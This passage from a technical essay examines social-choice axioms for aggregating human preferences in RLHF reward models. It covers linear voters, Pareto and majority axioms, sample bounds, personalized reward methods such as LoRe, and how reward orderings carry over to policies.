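The negative result requires voters with opposite weight vectors. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, consider a population whose weight vectors all lie on one side of some plane through the origin, for example because everyone puts a positive weight on the same feature. One comparison per voter then determines the distribution of weight vectors, because the answers determine the difference between the density of voters at $v$ and at $-v$, and one of these densities is always zero. But small errors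 in the measured shares of voters can cause large errors in the estimated distribution.

Voters could also report whether their preference is strong. One such answer per voter determines the whole distribution, provided everyone uses the same threshold for "strong". This holds for almost any threshold, but the paper gives no sample size because the estimate becomes unstable near certain thresholds.

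### Decisions that the moments allow

To penalize divisive responses, a developer can score each response by the voters' average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the multiple is one half, a response that everyone values at 0.3 beats one with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, also favors responses that leave nobody with very little utility. Instead of a single response, a developer can choose a set and let each voter use their favorite.

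| Goal | Moments required | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | First | Ignores inequality |
| Average minus a penalty for spread | First two | By the paper's bound, halving the error takes 16 times as many voters |
| Highest Nash welfare | First few | Utilities must be positive and within a known range |
| Best set of responses | Order $d/\varepsilon$ | Thousands of moments for a text embedding |

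Two moments are enough to estimate Nash welfare with an error below 0.04 if the highest possible utility is four times the lowest. The result for sets of responses shows what is possible in principle but is far from a usable method. The paper is entirely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how well these estimates work on real annotators.

### What a welfare bound permits

A rule can meet its welfare bound and still violate PO. Suppose two voters have the weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$, and the candidates are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.4)$. Both voters prefer $a$. But the product of entries increases as a mixture shifts from $a$ to $b$, so the linear stable lottery rule picks $b$ whenever its coin lands tails. Even if it always picked $a$ on heads, $b$ would win half the time. The voters would still get 85% of the attainable utility, far more than the rule guarantees.

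This is easy to repair on a fixed list of candidates because, as Ebadian and colleagues note, moving probability from a candidate to one that everybody prefers never makes the distortion worse. Conflicts with PMC are harder to remove. In the three-voter example from the section on averaging, the majority's candidate has the lower total utility even when each voter's weights sum to 1.

The distortion rules also produce only a winner or a lottery over existing responses, but RLHF needs a reward. An estimated average weight vector provides one, and its error bound covers every response with those features. However, the bound is meaningful only if voters' utilities are comparable with each other, which neither PO nor PMC requires.

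The axioms depend only on the share of voters who prefer one candidate to another, which is what single comparisons measure. Every pair is tied in the two divided populations above, so PO and PMC allow any output in both, including a response that half the voters hate when another would leave everyone indifferent.

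## New prompts and voters whom the features do not describe

An estimate of the voters' average weight vector can score a response to any prompt, but only if each voter applies the same weights to every prompt. Ge and colleagues assume this in their method, which asks each voter for one comparison. They model a voter's utility for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as $\langle v, \Phi(x, y) \rangle$, where $\Phi$ jointly embeds the prompt and response and the voter's weight vector $v$ is the same for all prompts.

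### The same weights for every prompt

A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their features. If two pairs of responses have the same difference, the voter must therefore judge them alike, even if the pairs belong to different prompts.

Real preferences often depend on the prompt. For example, more detail usually makes a technical answer better but a condolence note worse. Suppose everyone prefers the long technical answer to the short one, but the short condolence note to the long one.

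| Candidate | Detail | Condolence prompt | Detail × condolence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long technical answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Short technical answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long condolence note | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Short condolence note | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If detail is the only feature, no weight satisfies both unanimous preferences, because the long response has 2 more units of detail in both cases. LCPO would return nothing. If nine tenths of the training comparisons concern technical answers, the Bradley–Terry weight is about 1.1. The reward then predicts that 90% of people prefer the long condolence note, although nobody does.

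The second feature, the type of prompt, does not help because it is the same for both responses and cancels. The third feature, the product of the first two, solves the problem. A weight of 1 on detail and −2 on the product gives the technical answers rewards of 3 and 1 and the notes −3 and −1. The linear model needs such products wherever a voter's preference depends on the prompt. A language model's embedding can contain them because the model processes the prompt and response together.

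The training prompts must also include some for which the product is not zero. If none of them asks for a condolence note, the product is zero in every comparison, so training never changes its weight. If that weight starts at zero, the reward is higher for long condolence notes than for short ones.

Product features also limit the directions in which two compared responses can differ. If a prompt calls for condolence to a degree $t$ between 0 and 1, adding $\delta$ units of detail changes the detail and product features by $(\delta, t\delta)$. This direction is never more than 45 degrees from the detail axis, so no two responses to one prompt differ in the product alone. Ge and colleagues' one-comparison method and Hollender and Kraiczy's PO theorem both require comparisons in every direction, so these features don't meet their conditions.

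Filling in the missing directions would require comparing responses to different prompts, for example a short condolence note and an equally short technical answer. Dai and Fleisig assume that such comparisons make sense. The idealized last step of RLHF doesn't require them, because it sets the probabilities of responses separately for each prompt, and adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves those probabilities unchanged. An axiom limited to directions that occur within a prompt would therefore be enough for this step, and easier to satisfy than whole-space PO.

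### Prompts as a sample of issues

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models voting when nobody can consider every prompt. Each prompt is an issue, and its responses are the possible outcomes. The data are a random sample of rankings, each from one person on one issue. A rule must use this sample to choose a collective ranking for every issue, including those outside the sample, and only some combinations of rankings are allowed. Linear rewards fit this model because each weight vector produces one combination.

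Suppose each issue has two outcomes. Qiu measures a combination by the probability that a random person agrees with it on a random issue. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, agreement in the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of agreement in the population for every allowed combination at once, if the sample size is at least

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, V \left( \ln V + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right).$$

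Here $c$ is an unspecified constant and $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of issues on which the allowed combinations can produce every pattern of answers. For linear rewards, $V$ is the number of features $d$. By this bound, quadratic rewards on 768 features need at least 385 times as many answers as linear rewards, because they have about 385 times as many coefficients.

Qiu's majority vote rule picks the allowed combination that agrees with the most answers in the sample. For linear rewards, this rule is linear Kemeny applied to the sampled comparisons. The bound implies that its agreement with the population is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

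This guarantee holds only on average over prompts. If condolence notes make up a tenth of the prompts and detail is the only feature, a reward that is wrong about every condolence note still reaches 90% agreement, the best possible. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts have the same distribution as the sampled ones, which may not be true if the training prompts were curated.

Qiu's Pareto axiom allows for conflicts like the one over detail. It applies when two allowed combinations differ on only one issue and everyone prefers the first combination's answer. The probability that the rule avoids the second combination must then approach 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. Majority vote satisfies the axiom because the first combination gains a vote whenever that issue appears in the sample, and the two tie on every other issue.

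This axiom is much weaker than PO. In the ring of preferences from the section on Kemeny's rule, linear Kemeny reversed a unanimous preference. Qiu's axiom permits this, because no linear reward could restore that preference without changing any of the others.

For prompts with three or more responses, Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem, using two more axioms. *Independence* requires the collective order of two responses to depend only on how people divide over those two. *Convergence* requires the rule to settle on one order as the sample grows, unless people are evenly divided. If every combination of rankings is allowed, no rule satisfies all three axioms. To prove this, Qiu splits the population into an odd number of equal blocs whose members share a ranking. No two responses can then tie, so convergence makes the rule deterministic in the limit and Arrow's theorem applies.

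A stronger theorem covers restricted sets of combinations. Qiu calls a preference $u \succ v$ *privileged* if every allowed combination that ranks $v$ above $u$ on that prompt is still allowed after the two are swapped and nothing else is changed. The impossibility holds if some prompt has a cycle of three or more privileged preferences. In this version, independence and convergence apply only to pairs that are privileged in both directions.

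Whether the theorem applies to linear rewards depends on how much the prompts share features. If there is only one prompt, with three responses that aren't on a line, all six rankings are feasible, so there is a cycle and the impossibility holds. With many prompts that share features, two weight vectors that disagree on one prompt will usually disagree on others too. If they always do, no swap can happen on its own, so nothing is privileged and the theorem doesn't apply. But the three axioms then require nothing, so even a rule that ignores the votes and always returns the same weights satisfies them.

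### Fitting weights to individual people

Predicting a person's answers to new comparisons is a better test of whether they are a linear voter than reproducing the answers used to fit the weights. With 4,096 features, every possible set of answers to up to 4,096 comparisons has a weight vector that reproduces it, provided the feature differences are linearly independent.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *LoRe* with a frozen embedding of 4,096 features from an existing reward model. Their method learns a small set of linear rewards, called a basis, from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards, so every person is a linear voter in the original embedding. For a new person, the method keeps the basis and fits only the weights. The table compares its accuracy on new people and new comparisons with that of a single linear Bradley–Terry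 reward for everyone.

| Data | New people | Comparisons from each | One reward for all | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated people have linear utilities by construction, since each utility is a weighted sum of the scores of ten reward models. The other two rows are about real people. On PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, about four answers per person raised accuracy by ten points. This suggests a few shared directions describe much of how these people differ. The gain on Reddit summaries was only 2.4 points, or 6.2 when each person in the training set supplied 100 comparisons instead of 150.

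Even with personal weights, the reward was wrong on 29% of the PRISM comparisons. We can't tell how much of this error comes from people choosing inconsistently and how much from a failure of linearity without knowing how often people would repeat their own choices. The new prompts also came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the test doesn't show whether weights learned from technical questions carry over to condolence notes.

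The basis also makes unanimity easier to check. Dai and Fleisig define unanimity for a whole population, including people nobody has asked. If every person's reward for $a$ exceeds their reward for $b$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the collective reward for $a$ must also exceed that for $b$ by more than $\varepsilon$. In the *LoRe* model, the difference between a person's rewards for $a$ and $b$ is a weighted average of the differences under the basis rewards. So if every basis reward is higher for $a$ than for $b$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the same is true for every person the model can represent and for any collective reward that is a weighted average of the basis rewards.

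*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trained the embedding together with the personal weights. The paper simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new people, the model predicted their preferences on test prompts about 70% of the time. These preferences were exactly linear in the 13 features, but the model had to learn its own features, so its errors show that a linear voter can be hard to predict when the right features are unknown.

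The same work examines how many people to ask. Suppose $m$ people answer $n$ comparisons each. For a fixed model, the variance of the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right),$$

where $W$ is the average variance within one person's answers and $B$ is the variance between people's average losses. More answers from the same people reduce only the first term. If $W = 0.09$ and $B = 0.01$, then 10,000 answers from 100 people give a standard error of about 0.010, while one answer from each of 10,000 people gives 0.003. Barreto and colleagues' error bound therefore favors asking as many people as possible, although fitting personal weights takes several answers from the same person.

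Tests against nonlinear models give mixed results. One such model, VPL, turns a person's comparisons into a code and feeds it to a neural network along with the response's embedding. Bose and colleagues found that it correctly predicted new people's choices on PRISM only 58.2% of the time, worse than a single reward for everyone. But in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), VPL was the strongest of several personalized reward models, including *LoRe*, at selecting text for individual users, though that test measured word overlap with a reference text instead of people's choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) also beat VPL on PRISM, with a generative reward model that writes a scoring scheme for each user and borrows schemes from similar users. Linear voters are thus a useful approximation when each person supplies few answers, but these results don't establish that people's preferences are linear.

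Another objection is conceptual. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) notes that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, color or size. A feature that marks footballs would make this person's preferences linear, but like slack, it would fit the listed candidates without helping to predict how the person would rank a new one, such as a volleyball.

### Written principles as voters

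Hollender and Kraiczy argue that linearity is more realistic for a few written principles than for a crowd of annotators. A principle such as "prefer the less toxic response" concerns a single concept, while a person weighs many concepts and may weigh them differently from one prompt to the next. Their argument relies on the Linear Representation Hypothesis, which holds that some concepts correspond to directions in an embedding and which, they note, researchers who study the internal workings of networks have found useful. Ge and colleagues make a stronger claim by relying on it for people's preferences, because every concept that matters to a person must then have a direction.

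The *LoRe* experiment provides some evidence for principles. In its most diverse setting, almost every simulated person follows one of ten reward models, much as a voter in Hollender and Kraiczy's model follows one principle. The ten models are separate neural networks, yet directions in the embedding of a single reward model predicted the simulated people's choices 93% of the time on new prompts. The test was fairly easy, however, because it compared only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, and a single direction for everyone reached 86%.

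An error rate of 7% also matters more for unanimity than for average accuracy. If the directions for three principles are each wrong on 7% of pairs, up to 21% of pairs could have at least one direction wrong. On those pairs, PO for the three directions wouldn't guarantee PO for the principles.

Some principles are probably closer to linear than others. Helpfulness depends on what the user asked, as the condolence note shows, so it can be a direction only if the embedding already combines the prompt and response in the right way. Toxicity depends less on the prompt, though a response that quotes an insult to explain it differs from one that insults the user.

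People still disagree when principles are used as voters. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution, the written set of principles, is itself a product of aggregation, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between its principles. PO for the principles therefore guarantees nothing to people whose concerns the constitution leaves out.

### An embedding that changes during training

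The theorems for linear rewards treat the embedding as fixed, but reward training usually changes it. Changes that only rotate or stretch the feature space are harmless, like the earlier change of units.

Other changes to the features can make a linear voter nonlinear. Suppose a voter has weights $(1, 1)$ and training replaces the second feature with its square. In the original features, the voter prefers $(0, 1)$ to $(0.8, 0)$, by 1 to 0.8, but prefers $(0.8, 2)$ to $(0, \sqrt{5})$, by 2.8 to about 2.24. In both pairs, moving from the point whose first feature is 0.8 to the point whose first feature is 0 changes the new features by $(-0.8, 1)$. The voter accepts this move in the first pair and rejects it in the second, so no weights on the new features describe this voter.

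Comparisons that a developer balances before training may also become unbalanced, since every change in the embedding can alter their lengths and directions. The theorem that restores PO would have to apply to the final embedding, which doesn't exist when the developer collects the data.

Training on pooled answers may also discard features on which people differ. If half the voters like a feature and half dislike it equally, its best collective weight is zero, so training does little to make the network represent it. Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained on pooled answers and refitted its last layer to each new person's ten comparisons. The refitted model did no better than the original, and they attribute this to missing features. However, the *LoRe* method improved predictions with an embedding from a reward model that also didn't distinguish between people. *LoRe* used a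 basis that left far fewer numbers to fit for each person, so the refit may have failed because ten comparisons were too few for a whole layer.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) studied what happens when the responses change along with the embedding. Their paper, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, is the source of the merging loss and agreement cost in the section on richer rewards. It also shows that repeated training can make majority cycles more common among the responses in use.

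The earlier example with three good responses in a cycle and one bad response illustrates this. If all four are equally likely, three random draws produce the whole cycle 9% of the time, rising to 22% once training has eliminated the bad response. Dong and colleagues prove that cycles become more common whenever the responses in them gain enough probability, and nothing in the training procedure prevents this. Their analysis of the loss also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

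### From the reward to the policy

PO and PMC constrain the reward, but users see the responses that the language model writes. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward can satisfy an axiom that the resulting policy (the model's probabilities for its responses) violates. One reason is that these probabilities also depend on how likely each response was before the last stage of training.

The reward's order determines only which response's probability is multiplied by the larger factor, so the model can still write the lower-scoring response more often. Suppose everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, and the reward scores $a$ higher by 1. The model initially writes $a$ 1% of the time and $b$ 50% of the time. If $\beta$, the weight on the reward, is 1, the trained model still writes $b$ about 18 times as often as $a$. For $a$ to become more likely than $b$, $\beta$ would have to exceed 3.9.

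A reward can even satisfy PO and PMC on a list and still lead to a policy that is worse for every voter. Suppose one voter has weights $(1, 0)$ and another has $(0, 1)$, so the utilities in the table equal the feature values. The collective weights are $(-1, -1.01)$, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Response | Voter 1's utility | Voter 2's utility | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
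| $a$ | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10% | 51% |
| $b$ | 6 | 6 | −12.06 | 80% | 7% |
| $c$ | 0 | 10 | −10.1 | 10% | 42% |

The voters disagree on every pair, so the axioms require nothing. The policy moves probability from the compromise, $b$, to the two extremes. Voter 1's average utility falls from 5.8 to 5.5, and voter 2's falls from 5.8 to 4.6.

Whole-space PO rules out these collective weights because they lie outside the voters' cone. For weights inside the cone, the average reward is a sum of the voters' average utilities with nonnegative coefficients. The last step never lowers the average reward, so it can't make every voter worse off.

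However, this protects only one voter. If the collective weights equaled voter 1's, a large $\beta$ would make the model write $a$ almost every time, leaving voter 2 with a utility close to zero.
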